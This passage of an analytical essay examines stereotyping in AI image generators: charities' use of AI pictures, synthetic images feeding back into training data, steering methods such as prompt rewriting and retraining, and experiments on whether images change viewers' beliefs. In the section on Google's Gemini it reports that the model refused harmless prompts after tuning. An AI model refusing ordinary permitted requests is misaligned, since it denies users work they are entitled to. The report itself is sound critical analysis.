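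The gap is too large to be chance, but Reddit may have shown the two sets to different kinds of people. The charity had also deliberately left mistakes in the AI pictures, and some commenters suspected fraud. It liked AI pictures partly because it wanted emotions that suited its message, and real children can't look sad on request.

### Consent, witness and trust

Bracegirdle (2026), in *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*, argues that replacing a real person with an AI picture doesn't protect that person, because the picture is a composite of decades of possibly biased pictures. This goes too far, since the AI picture does spare a particular child from exposure. The argument works better for groups. Ugandans who are tired of seeing thatched huts don't benefit when the hut is invented, and nobody asked them about the picture. Benest similarly argues that the communities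 depicted are still objectified even when the individuals are invented.

Bracegirdle co-founded the Saltways, a company that makes films for charities, so she has a commercial interest in the alternatives. Still, one of them answers the privacy argument well. Her company worked with an abuse survivor on an animated film that kept the survivor anonymous and let her shape how it told her story.

A photograph also shows that a photographer was there. At the panel described in *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, the Swiss photographer Basil Stücheli said that AI "cannot be on a certain place in a certain time". This matters most when people dispute what happened. In *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering*, Jumbert notes that proving violations of the laws of war relies heavily on pictures, and that people already dismiss real photographs of children in Gaza as fake. An organisation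 that publishes images of invented victims could make it easier to dismiss real victims, including those other organisations have documented. Jumbert therefore wants aid organisations to treat trust in pictures as something they share, instead of each setting its own policy.

### The photographer's brief

Other critics think the software gets too much of the blame. Reda Sadki, who runs a health programme at the Geneva Learning Foundation, told the panel that AI made existing demand for stereotypes cheaper and easier to satisfy. He argued that an organisation with colonial ideas will get the same picture from a $2,000-a-day photographer as from a $50-a-month subscription. In an earlier article, he wrote that the problem is the sector's "colonial mindset", not AI.

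Alenichev said at the panel that people ask charities to publish their prompts, but that charities have long sent photographers written briefs, often in "quite charged language", and would be very uncomfortable publishing those. He also thought it hypocritical for large organisations to refuse AI on ethical grounds when their old photographs fill the training data that poorer organisations now depend on.

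Both explanations can be right, because they concern different steps. Demand explains why someone chooses to publish a picture of a sad child beside a white volunteer, but not why the volunteer was white when the prompt didn't mention race. A model will still give a stereotyped image to a fundraiser who didn't have the stereotype in mind, and who may be too busy to reject it.

It is also unclear whether the demand for these images reflects what works. Kate Kardol, a consultant to aid organisations, asked whether charities that rely on pictures of crying children have data showing that they raise more money, or are just following habit.

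### How common it is

A collection of AI pictures shows that some organisations use them, but not how many, because a researcher who looks for AI pictures doesn't count the appeals that use photographs. Benest, who opposes the practice, says it is unclear how widely charities use AI stock pictures.

In a survey reported in *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery* (Bracegirdle, 2026), 19 of 116 British charity staff said their organisations used AI pictures, only three of them regularly. Another 18 had tried them and stopped. Charity Digital's *AI image guidelines for charities* reports that about 56 percent of the users (only ten or eleven people) had no labelling policy or labelled the pictures rarely or never. The survey covered pictures of every kind, not just those of poor or foreign people, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely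 to answer it.

The largest study of the pictures themselves, from the University of East Anglia, covered 171 AI pictures from 17 organisations. Nearly 70 percent were photorealistic, 85 percent were labelled as AI, and poverty was the most common theme, with 51 pictures. But Kershaw points out that 39 of the 171 came from Furniture Bank, a Canadian charity. If the researchers counted all 39 as labelled pictures of poverty, then among the other 132 pictures, about 80 percent were labelled and only 12, or 9 percent, showed poverty. Poverty might then be the most common theme more because of Furniture Bank than because of overseas aid.

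The university also analysed more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Only 80 discussed the cause, while 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI and 122 were about technical quality. Labelling the pictures didn't prevent this. The researchers conclude that AI pictures distract people from the cause. This is plausible, but the study has no matching comments on ordinary photographs, which may also stray from the cause.

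A YouGov poll of 2,097 people in Britain found that 69 percent opposed charities using AI to create fictional stories or images of the types of people they help, while 12 percent found it acceptable (Civil Society, *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds*, 2026). People who dislike the idea may still give to an appeal that uses it, particularly if they don't notice. None of these studies measured donations, and clicks, comments and opinions are only indirect evidence of them.

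Many aid organisations have decided whether to use AI pictures without waiting for such evidence. Most of those Jumbert spoke to said they never intend to use them. Signatories of a 2024 code of conduct from NetHope, a technology association for aid organisations, agree not to publish photorealistic AI pictures of vulnerable groups, including in fundraising. Britain's Fundraising Regulator has not gone as far. In *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*, written for the regulator in October 2026, Winyard says charities should apply its existing standard, which requires fundraising to be legal, open, honest and respectful.

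Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026) recommends published policies, less photorealism, and giving the communities depicted a say in both the prompts and the final pictures. Moving to illustrations would reduce the risk of deceiving donors, but illustrations can still show the white saviour stereotype, and of these recommendations only involving the communities addresses that.

### Smiling children in Gaza's ruins

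Contested AI images can also be hopeful. In October 2023 a Tunisian journalist posted an AI-generated image of three dusty children smiling among ruins with small Palestinian flags, and wrote that a better day would come. Many people shared it, apparently believing it was a photograph.

An essay from the Society for Cultural Anthropology sympathises with the wish for hopeful pictures but finds this one more disturbing than some gruesome AI images. It objects more to the comfort the picture gives than to its falseness, because reassuring distant viewers that the children can still smile glosses over the physical and psychological damage survivors will carry. The essay also calls the children generic "Middle Eastern" types and says the scene follows the conventions of romantic war reporting too closely to unsettle anyone.

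The picture of smiling children is evidence only of what the model draws, whereas a photograph would show that at least one child in Gaza had smiled. The journalist can hope for a better day whether or not the picture is real, but the comfort viewers take from the children's faces depends on it being real. There is still a reasonable defence of the picture, since real children do smile in wars and critics of aid photography have long asked for alternatives to passive victims like those in the Gaza pictures from DALL-E and DeepAI.

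Jumbert describes a harder case. After an Israeli air strike killed nine children of a surgeon in Gaza in May 2025, an AI-generated family portrait of her with all nine circulated. The picture refers to real people and is easier to share than a photograph of the aftermath. Jumbert compares such pictures to paintings of war, except that their photographic style invites confusion. Jumbert also argues that they make viewers complacent, but does not measure this effect.

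### Back into the training data

Developers collect pictures from the internet and stock libraries, so published AI pictures can become training data. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) warns that stereotyped AI pictures could make the next generation of models more biased.

Adobe has already trained its Firefly generator partly on AI-made pictures. They made up about 5 percent of the training images, included some from Midjourney, and came in through Adobe Stock, according to The Decoder, which cites a Bloomberg report. Adobe's 2024 bonus for contributors whose work trained Firefly also covered AI pictures, and contributors can't opt out of training, as PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe's Promises to Creators* (2024) reports.

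How much harm this does depends on the share of AI pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all real photographs of a country's homes show thatched huts, and that each generator triples the odds of a hut compared with its training data. The first generator draws huts 75 percent of the time. If a share α of the next training set comes from that generator, then

huts in training data = (1 − α)·0.5 + α·(huts in the previous generator's output)

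If 5 percent of the training pictures are synthetic (α = 5 percent), huts level off at about 76 percent of the output, however many generations follow. If α is 50 percent, they level off at about 87 percent. If every training picture is synthetic, the share of huts rises over successive generations from 75 to 90, 96 and 99 percent, and the other homes disappear. New photographs therefore limit the effect. But the effect depends on the synthetic share for each subject, which could be high for "poverty" even where it is 5 percent overall. PetaPixel's search for that word on Freepik turned up only AI pictures.

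Studies of this loop mostly look at picture quality. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models produced blurrier, less realistic or more uniform pictures after repeated training on generated ones. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) tested bias in image classifiers, using coloured digits and photographs of objects, and found that the change in bias depended on the data, the type of model and the quality of the generator.

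Pictures can also drift without any retraining. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, repeatedly had one model draw a person, a second describe the picture and the first draw from that description. The people became younger, and in pictures of emotions they also became more female. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), similar loops by Arend Hintze and colleagues ended in a few generic scenes, such as moody cityscapes, however varied the starting prompts. A developer who uses software to caption generated pictures for training would be running one turn of such a loop.

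Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of social bias in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of about 2.8 million captioned pictures with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They trained a version of CLIP on each mixture, ran similar tests with captioning models, and measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Some biases grew as the share of generated pictures rose, and others shrank.

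Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original pictures may already have had similar biases, so the generated ones added little bias. The blurred faces that Stable Diffusion drew may also have kept the new models from learning who was in the picture. Current generators draw faces well, so the second reason probably no longer applies.

The test also covered only one round of the loop, used models that interpret images rather than generate them, and didn't look at countries. It reused the original captions, so the generated images covered the same range of subjects as the real ones. Contributors who make images to sell under "poverty" have no such captions to follow and are more likely to copy images that already sell.

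## Ways of changing the defaults and what they do

New photographs reach the training data slowly, but people can change what an existing model draws much sooner. Researchers call this steering. Users can describe the picture in more detail, companies can add hidden instructions to prompts, and developers can retrain the model.

### Describing more of the picture

The simplest way to avoid a default is to write a more specific prompt. "A Hindu wedding in Kerala, with the bride in a cream and gold sari" leaves the model fewer choices than "a wedding in India". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states that the model should follow any attributes a user specifies, even if the result is historically wrong.

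More specific prompts help only users who know what to ask for, and a teacher in Finland may never have heard of the cream and gold sari. The model also has to follow the prompt. Adding "rich" to a prompt barely changed Stable Diffusion's picture of a Bangladeshi, and Midjourney rarely showed a Black doctor beside a white child when asked to. *ChatGPT image bias*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes a 2025 complaint from an Adobe Firefly user whose historical illustrations mixed ethnic groups despite explicit instructions.

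Users can also correct a finished picture. *Culture in Action* automates this by comparing the picture with a list of the clothes, objects, actions and settings that fit the country and activity. The software identifies what is missing or overdone and writes editing instructions for Google's Nano Banana. For a picture of a Brazilian celebration, the instructions might be to remove the favela and some of the flags. GPT-4o wrote the lists, and human checkers approved about 90 percent of the entries.

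*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested image generators and editing models on six countries and found that repeated rounds of editing can make a picture less faithful to the culture it depicts, a decline that doesn't show up in the usual automatic scores. The editing models also often relied on superficial cues to make a picture look like another country.

### Hidden instructions

Most people write short prompts, so companies add the detail themselves. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would vary the people it depicted to reflect the world's population when a user didn't specify race or gender. In December 2023 the researcher Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's instructions for describing images, which included a rule to assign people different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". Popular AI reported that the rule was gone by the next month.

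A company can add or withdraw such an instruction in an afternoon, but it applies to every user, including those who don't want it. One developer asked DALL-E 3 for an image of a girl called Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether their ethnicity could be left unspecified.

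Rewriting can also make results worse when a user has a precise request. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to recreate a target picture by writing prompts. Automatic rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over the older DALL-E 2 by 58 percent. Extra detail probably does the most harm when the user needs one specific image, as in this experiment, and may well help users who have only a vague idea.

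The best-known failure of such steering came in February 2024, three weeks after Google let its Gemini app generate images of people. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may not want, for example, football players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning affected prompts about particular historical settings, where a range was plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

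Google stopped generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the bias was "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines and more testing before launches, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

Raghavan does not explain whether the tuning was hidden text, retraining or both. Either way, Google had applied a rule meant for open-ended prompts to prompts where history determined the answer. By late 2025, Google's Nano Banana Pro had the opposite problem, producing images of white volunteers in Africa.

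### The cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much historical accuracy such instructions cost. They collected 756 pairs of a historical event and a role in it, and had GPT-4o work out from Wikipedia which races or genders took part. Two people checked 130 of the answers and found about 93 percent correct. The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw the people in each role, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse gender / racial groups", and used a classifier to sort the faces. One of their scores is

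excess diversity = (groups in the picture − groups in the historical record) / all possible groups

Without either of the two phrases tested, DALL-E 3 showed an average of about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture, or 19.0 percent of the seven possible groups. With the phrases, it averaged 2.0 and 2.2 groups too many (28.4 and 31.0 percent), and its accuracy on which races took part fell from 64.9 percent to 56.6 and 56.4 percent.

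The paper's headline figure, a 182 percent rise in excess diversity, sounds much worse than the results for race alone because it averages rises of 50 and 63 percent for race with rises of more than 300 percent for gender, which started at only 5.2 percent. For one phrase, the results table also gives DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion identical gender scores, to two decimals, on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The figures for race are more reliable than those for gender.

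The 1.3 extra groups that DALL-E 3 drew without any phrase may be partly measurement error. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports that the same classifier was right 72 percent of the time on labelled photographs. If it judged six faces independently at that rate, it would get all six right only 14 percent of the time, so it would usually count a picture of six white men as mixed. The error affects pictures made with and without the phrase, so the increase between them is better evidence than either count alone.

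Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a language model looks up who took part in an event and adds the answer to the prompt before DALL-E 3 draws the image. With Wikipedia as the source and the diversity phrase still in the prompt, accuracy on the races involved rose to 69.5 percent, higher than with no diversity phrase. The number of extra racial groups shown fell to about one. The answer key also came from Wikipedia, so the test favours this method. The method would have less to look up for events without an article, such as a village wedding.

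### Retraining for a chosen mix

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate 10,000 pictures of "a person" and sorted them with their own classifier. Of the people shown, 47 percent were White, 33 percent Black, 5 percent Indian and 3 percent Asian, and 65 percent were men. In a sample of 88,714 faces from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, 63 percent were White, and men and women were equally common. SDXL generated a smaller share of White people and a larger share of men than the sample contains, so the training pictures alone don't explain its default. The sample is rough because it includes only high-resolution pictures with keywords such as "face" or "man".

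The researchers built two modified versions of SDXL. The first, SDXL-Inc (for "inclusive"), is meant to produce a chosen mix of race and gender. They used SDXL to draw people in 21 professions for each of 12 combinations of six racial groups and two genders, such as Indian women. They then retrained SDXL separately on each of the 12 collections, leaving race and gender out of the captions. A model trained only on pictures of Indian women captioned "doctor" learns to draw an Indian woman when the prompt is just "doctor". The retraining produced 12 sets of weights, the numbers that determine what a model draws. For each new picture, the software picks one set at random, with odds that match the chosen mix, such as 1 in 12 for each set if the mix is equal.

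They also tried to get the same mix without retraining, by putting GPT-4 between the user and SDXL. GPT-4 checks whether the prompt names a profession, a gender, and a country, nationality or race. If the prompt leaves race or gender open, the system adds one at random.

| Profession and group drawn | SDXL | SDXL-Inc | SDXL with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, White | 80.5% | 17.4% | 17.1% |
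| Accountant, Latino | 0.7% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Security guard, Black | 87.5% | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| Sushi chef, Asian | 91.7% | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Doctor, women | 4.9% | 50.4% | 50.0% |

Both methods removed most of the old pattern, and SDXL-Inc also worked for words it wasn't retrained on. For "terrorist", SDXL drew Middle Eastern people most often and never drew a White person, while SDXL-Inc drew the six groups much more evenly. Latino accountants remained rare, possibly because the classifier is particularly bad at recognising Latino faces.

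An equal mix can make images less accurate, as with the sushi chefs. Many sushi chefs work in Japan, so 17 percent is probably further from the truth than 92 percent. GPT-4's check didn't prevent this because "sushi chef" names no country, though it should leave "a chef in Japan" alone. SDXL-Inc has no such check. As the researchers describe it, the random choice of weights doesn't depend on the prompt, so "a chef in Japan" could get weights trained to draw White women.

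### Retraining for more varied faces

SDXL also made people within a group look alike. In a small sample of its pictures of Middle Eastern people, all the men had beards and brown skin, and the women all seemed to wear traditional dress. AlDahoul and colleagues therefore built a second version, SDXL-Div (for "diversity"), which widens the range of faces within each group.

They downloaded a public collection of varied portraits from the photo site Flickr and used their classifier to label each face by race. They then retrained SDXL on about 16,000 of these photographs, with captions such as "a photo of a Middle Eastern person". To test the result, they generated 1,000 pictures per group and calculated the average similarity between each face and the others in its group, on a scale where 1 means identical.

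The average similarity between faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people, men and women together, and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinos. In the original SDXL, Middle Eastern faces were the most alike and White faces the least. The researchers also showed some of these pictures to survey participants to test whether the change affected their beliefs.

Classifier errors may account for some of the new variety. The classifier was right about 78 percent of the time when sorting photographs into six groups, and Middle Eastern faces were among the hardest to classify. Some of the 1,551 photographs it labelled Middle Eastern probably show people from other groups, which would widen the range of faces that a model trained on them learns to draw. The researchers also give no similarity score for real photographs, so there's no way to tell whether faces that score 0.41 are too uniform, too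 varied or about right.

### Retraining country by country

Race and gender say nothing about what people are doing or where. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, retrained an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, separately for each of 16 countries, on 100 pictures per country that newer commercial models had generated. Their method has an adjustable strength α:

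new weights = original weights + α·(retrained weights − original weights)

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 it is fully retrained. GPT-4o rated the pictures from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the culture, how exaggerated they were, and how much they contained that didn't belong. The last column combines the three ratings, and higher scores are better.

| Activities and strength | Fit (high is good) | Exaggeration (low is good) | Invention (low is good) | Overall |
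|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training pictures, α = 0 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| In the training pictures, α = 0.7 | 4.56 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| In the training pictures, α = 1 | 4.49 | 2.39 | 1.26 | 4.28 |
| New, α = 0 | 3.42 | 2.35 | 1.99 | 3.69 |
| New, α = 0.7 | 3.70 | 2.44 | 1.79 | 3.82 |
| New, α = 1 | 3.62 | 2.78 | 1.88 | 3.65 |

For activities that appeared in the training pictures, a strength of 0.7 improved every rating. For new activities, the overall gain shrank from 0.71 to 0.13, and exaggeration went up slightly. The model seems to have learned a lot about how specific activities look in a country, such as shaking hands in Iran, but much less about the country in general. At full strength, the pictures were more exaggerated than those of the original model in both tests, and at α = 2 some became incoherent.

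Retraining only one block of the network worked nearly as well as retraining all of it. It scored 4.41 overall by the same formula, with less exaggeration (1.88). The researchers made all the test pictures from one fixed random seed and rated each one separately, so the scores don't measure how varied the pictures are.

Companies presumably want one model that works for every country, which is harder to build. When Malakouti and colleagues averaged the changes for 15 countries and tested the result on the sixteenth, the overall score was 3.57, below the original model's 3.75. Giving more weight to countries whose customs, as described by a language model, were similar to those of the test country raised the best version's score to 3.82. People from 11 countries ranked this version's pictures against those from the original model and from the same merging method without the weights, and it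 came first in 10 countries.

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of steering the few neurons they linked to culture. One multiplies the activity of those neurons by a factor set by hand, and the other trains a small extra module at the same layer. They report that both make pictures match the culture of the prompt's language better without losing variety. But in their test, another AI identifies the culture from the picture alone, which favours whatever is most recognisable, so a stereotyped picture such as a runner in front of the pyramids would pass easily.

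### Models built on regional data

Instead of repairing a Western model, a developer could train one on pictures from the region. There is little evidence on how well this works. Kalaido, the Indian generator, drew people in sensible clothes, but this is based on only six published pictures.

Malakouti and colleagues retrained a model on local photographs, but it did no better on new activities, scoring 3.68 against the original model's 3.69. Annotators from the countries concerned preferred the version trained on generated pictures in 62 percent of comparisons. The researchers point out that good photographs are hard to collect for poorer countries and that automatic web searches bring in irrelevant ones. A carefully chosen collection might do better. Shi and colleagues assembled one with 7,932 samples from 15 language regions, checked each picture by hand, and asked experts to review the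 categories and some of the samples.

Local photographs can contain local clichés too. A collection of Indian wedding pictures from photographers' websites would mostly show the weddings of families who could afford a photographer. Developers may also filter a model to suit their own country's politics, as some of Kandinsky's refusals suggest.

### What companies now publish

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum contains its most detailed figures on the people its models depict. For prompts that ask for a single person, such as "a doctor", without specifying race or gender, the share of White people fell from 90 percent with DALL-E 3 to 67 percent with GPT-4o's image generation, and the share of men fell from 86 to 79 percent.

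Most of the new variety came from Black people, whose share rose from 0 to 19 percent. The combined share of East Asian, South-East Asian and Indian people fell from 7 to 4 percent, though well over half of humanity lives in Asia. OpenAI also reports that a set of 20 pictures included more than one race for 85 percent of prompts, up from 52 percent. That is a low standard, since a set with 19 White doctors and one Black doctor would meet it.

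The same document reports a test of prompts that call for people from a particular group, such as "the founding fathers". The people drawn matched the expected group 97 percent of the time, up from 92 percent for DALL-E 3. Variety and historical accuracy improved together, so the loss of accuracy that Wan and colleagues measured isn't inevitable.

None of these figures concern countries, clothes or settings. OpenAI's later system cards, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and the 2.5 release in September, report tests for violence, sexual content, hate and other rule-breaking, but have no section on demographic bias. A stereotyped setting, such as a desert behind a Saudi dentist, breaks none of these rules, so the tests don't cover it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card lists an automatic rating for factuality and another for the variety of styles in "non-natural images",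 which doesn't measure variety in how places or peoples are depicted.

### What a good default would be

SDXL-Inc can match any target mix, but somebody has to choose the target. People have proposed or implied several rules for choosing, and these rules give different answers for "a wedding in India", which names a place, and "a refugee camp", which doesn't.

Dehdashtian and colleagues measure a stereotype by how far a trait's share in a model's pictures exceeds its real share, which implies that pictures should match the population. Wan and colleagues apply much the same rule to history. The best argument for the rule is that anyone can check the result and people who see many pictures will get a roughly true impression. In India's 2011 census, about 80 percent of people were Hindu, 14 percent Muslim, 2 percent Christian and 2 percent Sikh, so a hundred weddings could follow those shares.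 But nobody counts weddings by dress or budget. Most users also see only a few pictures, and more than half of all sets of four would include no Muslim wedding.

For the refugee camp, a matching model would often draw Rohingya families in Bangladesh, where about a million Rohingya live in camps. Population figures give no basis for choosing between a queue for water, a barber's shop and a football match, and that choice largely determines whether the picture is stereotyped.

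Google and OpenAI have both aimed for a wide range instead. This helps show small groups, such as the Indigenous community that a Bangladeshi interviewee could not find in Stable Diffusion's pictures, and gives a user who gets four pictures different depictions to choose from. It also suits refugee camps, which vary widely. Some are rows of tents, while many Palestinian camps have become crowded concrete neighbourhoods.

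It works less well for the wedding, because equal shares for the four religions would make a quarter of the weddings Sikh. If the range covered race as well, the bride might be Norwegian, which would repeat Google's mistake with Gemini. OpenAI's addendum calls for "a relevant range of possibilities", but a developer still has to decide what is relevant. One compromise is to allow only kinds of wedding that exist and show each in proportion to the square root of its share. About 58 of every hundred weddings would then be Hindu, 24 Muslim, 9 Christian and 9 Sikh.

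A third rule is to follow the judgement of the people depicted, which is roughly the position of Kiden and colleagues. The best evidence for it is the contrast between their Swiss and Ugandan raters. Their results also varied by subject. Raters judged only 15 percent of the breakfast pictures demeaning, while birthdays had the most stereotypes and the most demeaning pictures. A wedding is closer to a birthday than to a breakfast, so local judgement may be especially useful there.

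It is hard to decide whose judgement should count. Students in India complained that a prompt for an Indian bride produced only North Indian weddings, which a panel from Delhi might not have noticed. For "a refugee camp", deferring to the people depicted has a strong moral appeal, because camp residents have had little say in how others picture them. But residents may disagree about whether outsiders should see a tidy classroom or the mud, and none of these studies asked them.

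Popular AI and the users it quotes want image generators to add nothing that users didn't ask for. One user was drawing a storyboard and found that a character's ethnicity changed from picture to picture, which makes the tool useless for storyboards. Adding nothing unrequested would also have kept many Union Jacks out of pictures of Britain, since prompt rewriting added them.

But a picture of a wedding has to show the bride wearing something. If nobody adds details to "a wedding in India", the model's training pictures and tuning determine what appears, and for plain Indian prompts FLUX.2 drew bindis, dhotis and curry. If the user drops "in India", the result will probably look American and modern, judging by what *Exposing Blindspots* found for prompts without a country. A prompt for a refugee camp could still produce the lone sad child familiar from stock photo libraries, even without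 a hidden instruction.

The system could instead ask the user. This approach seems to have no prominent advocate, though SDXL-Inc comes close by letting users set the mix, as does Fair Diffusion, an earlier method that lets them add instructions about fairness. OpenAI prefers to guess, and its eventual goal is to adapt open prompts to the user's location. That makes sense for "a wedding", since someone in Mumbai probably has an Indian one in mind, but not for "a wedding in India", where it could show users in Germany images that match German expectations of India.

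When a user requests a picture of an Indian wedding, asking which region or community they mean would settle most of what to show, if they know enough to answer. Asking an editor which camp they want shown, and in what year, might remind them that real photographs exist. But a fundraiser might just answer "a sad child", and few people will want a question before every picture. A model could instead offer several different pictures, and the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 can already make several from one prompt. This helps only if the pictures differ in ways that matter. Four versions of the same North Indian bride would not show a teacher in Finland that weddings in Kerala look different.

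## Whether the images change what viewers believe

One reason to show the Finnish teacher several kinds of Indian wedding is that pictures may shape what people believe about India. This reason holds only if five things are true. The model's default has to be narrow, and people have to see enough of its pictures for that to matter. The pictures have to change what viewers believe, and the change has to last after they stop looking. More varied default pictures also have to shift those beliefs back.

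The audits show that models have a narrow default depiction of many countries, but they mostly assume the other four conditions. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of these, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41 percent sure that all four hold (0.8⁴). Few experiments test these conditions, and nearly all of those that do concern race, gender or looks rather than countries.

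### Years of television

People who expect pictures to shape beliefs often cite cultivation theory, which the American communication scholar George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s to explain the effects of television. Gerbner thought that no single programme changes a viewer much, but that thousands of hours of similar programmes gradually teach people to see the world as television portrays it. American dramas showed far more violent crime than there was in real life, so he expected heavy viewers to overestimate their own risk of becoming victims. When his team compared viewers' answers, heavy viewers were more fearful than light viewers.

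People choose how much television they watch, so this comparison is weak evidence that watching it changes their beliefs. Someone afraid to go out in the evening may watch more as a result. The link is also small. In 1997 Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of such studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09.

Gerbner's argument partly fits image generators, because they show millions of users similar pictures of Lagos, much as television once showed millions of Americans similar police dramas. But Americans watched television for hours a day, and few people look at generated pictures of Lagos.

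AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases, yet non-inclusive content dominates popular culture*, appeal to the theory directly. They found that magazine covers and film posters shifted people's answers within one short survey, and argue that such shifts could add up because people see these pictures everywhere. That depends on how quickly each shift fades. Suppose each exposure moves a belief by d, and a share r of any shift is left by the time of the next exposure. After many exposures, the shift settles at

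total shift = d / (1 − r)

In an invented case, one exposure to stereotyped images moves a viewer's estimate by 2 percentage points, and half of any shift fades within a week. Weekly exposure would eventually move the estimate 4 points from where it started. Daily exposure would move it 21 points, because about 91% of the shift remains from one day to the next, though a real belief would level off sooner. With one exposure every two months, the total would stay at about 2 points because almost all of each shift fades before the next exposure.

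Nobody seems to have counted how often people see generated pictures of a given country. OpenAI's figure of 3 billion images a week is for pictures made, and many of those may be seen only by the person who requested them. Real photographs also dilute the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person in Finland sees 50 pictures of Lagos a year, and that markets appear in 60 percent of the photographs and 95 percent of the generated pictures. If 10 of the 50 are generated, the share showing markets rises from 60 to 67 percent. An experiment that compares generated pictures with no pictures would not measure this dilution, because in ordinary life a generated picture mostly replaces a photograph that may itself be a cliché.

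### Six pictures and a question

In the most direct test, AlDahoul and colleagues showed people pictures from SDXL and from their two retrained versions, SDXL-Inc and SDXL-Div. They ran four preregistered studies, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. The participants were US residents whose first language was English.

Each participant saw six pictures, answered a few questions about each one, such as the person's age and race, and then answered a final question about the whole group. Some participants saw a uniform set and others a varied one. The researchers also told some that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. A separate group of 135 people answered each final question without seeing any pictures.

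| Final question: what percentage of... | Uniform set | Varied set | Estimate after uniform set | Estimate after varied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White? | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant change | Lower |
| US accountants, maths scientists or tailors are men? | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher | Lower |
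| Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six bearded men | Varying facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | Six women with covered heads | Three covered, three not | Higher | Lower |

The last two columns compare each group with the people who saw no pictures. Varied pictures lowered the estimate in all four studies, and uniform ones raised it in three. The exception makes sense if participants already assumed that most chefs and journalists were White, since they would then learn nothing new from six more White faces.

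The researchers call a lower estimate less biased, but it could also be less accurate. If 80 percent of American dietitians are White, a participant whose guess drops from 75 to 65 percent after seeing images in which one dietitian in six is White is now further from the truth. Similarly, most women in Egypt and Yemen cover their hair, so a set of images in which half do may lead viewers to underestimate the share for the region.

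It is also unclear whether participants changed their beliefs or only their survey answers. They had described the facial hair of six men just before being asked how many Middle Eastern men have beards. They could easily have guessed what the researchers were interested in, and those without a firm opinion might have based their answers on the images they had seen.

Even a sincere answer may reflect a weak belief. An American might guess that 60 percent of Middle Eastern men have beards, but hold that view only as firmly as if it came from meeting 20 such men, 12 of them bearded. Counting the six pictures of bearded men as six more men would raise the estimate to 18 out of 26, or 69 percent. For someone who had met 200 men, it would rise from 60 to only 61 percent. If viewers reason like this, pictures should matter most for places they know little about, and a few real encounters would undo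 the effect. The studies did not compare people who knew the region with people who didn't, so they can't test this.

### Vogue covers and film posters

The same laboratory's earlier experiments with magazine covers and posters show that generated pictures aren't special in this respect. Each experiment had 600 American participants, 200 of whom saw no pictures. The others saw eight, with unrelated questions in between, which hid the purpose somewhat better.

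In one experiment, participants saw eight *Vogue* covers, either all with White models or with two models from each of four racial groups. They then rated how well words such as "beautiful" and "classy" fitted each group. The diverse set raised ratings of Asian people by 8.9 points and of Latinos by 5.1 points, compared with seeing no covers. Ratings of Black people rose by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

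But the diverse covers also raised the ratings of White people, from 55.7 to 63.9. Looking at glamorous covers seems to have made most groups look more glamorous. Compared with no covers, the diverse set narrowed the gap between Asian and White people by less than a point and left Latinos 3 points further behind. The diverse set compares better with the all-White covers, which raised the ratings of White people just as much and had no significant effect on the ratings of other groups. Whether the diverse set reduced bias therefore depends on what viewers would otherwise have seen.

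Participants who saw the film posters with diverse casts put the share of leadership positions held by Black and Latino people about 4 points higher than participants who saw no posters, but the estimate for Asian people did not change significantly. Across the whole experiment, the average estimates were 62 percent White, 26 percent Asian, 25 percent Black and 19 percent Latino. These add up to 132 percent, so the answers are loose impressions and a 4-point shift is hard to interpret.

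In a third experiment, posters of actresses in revealing clothes raised participants' agreement that women in the media "are cast for their looks" by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. Posters of actresses in ordinary clothes made no significant difference. This is the reverse of the results for chefs and journalists, where only the non-stereotyped pictures had an effect. More varied default images may keep a stereotyped belief from getting stronger without weakening it.

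### Who looks like a financial manager

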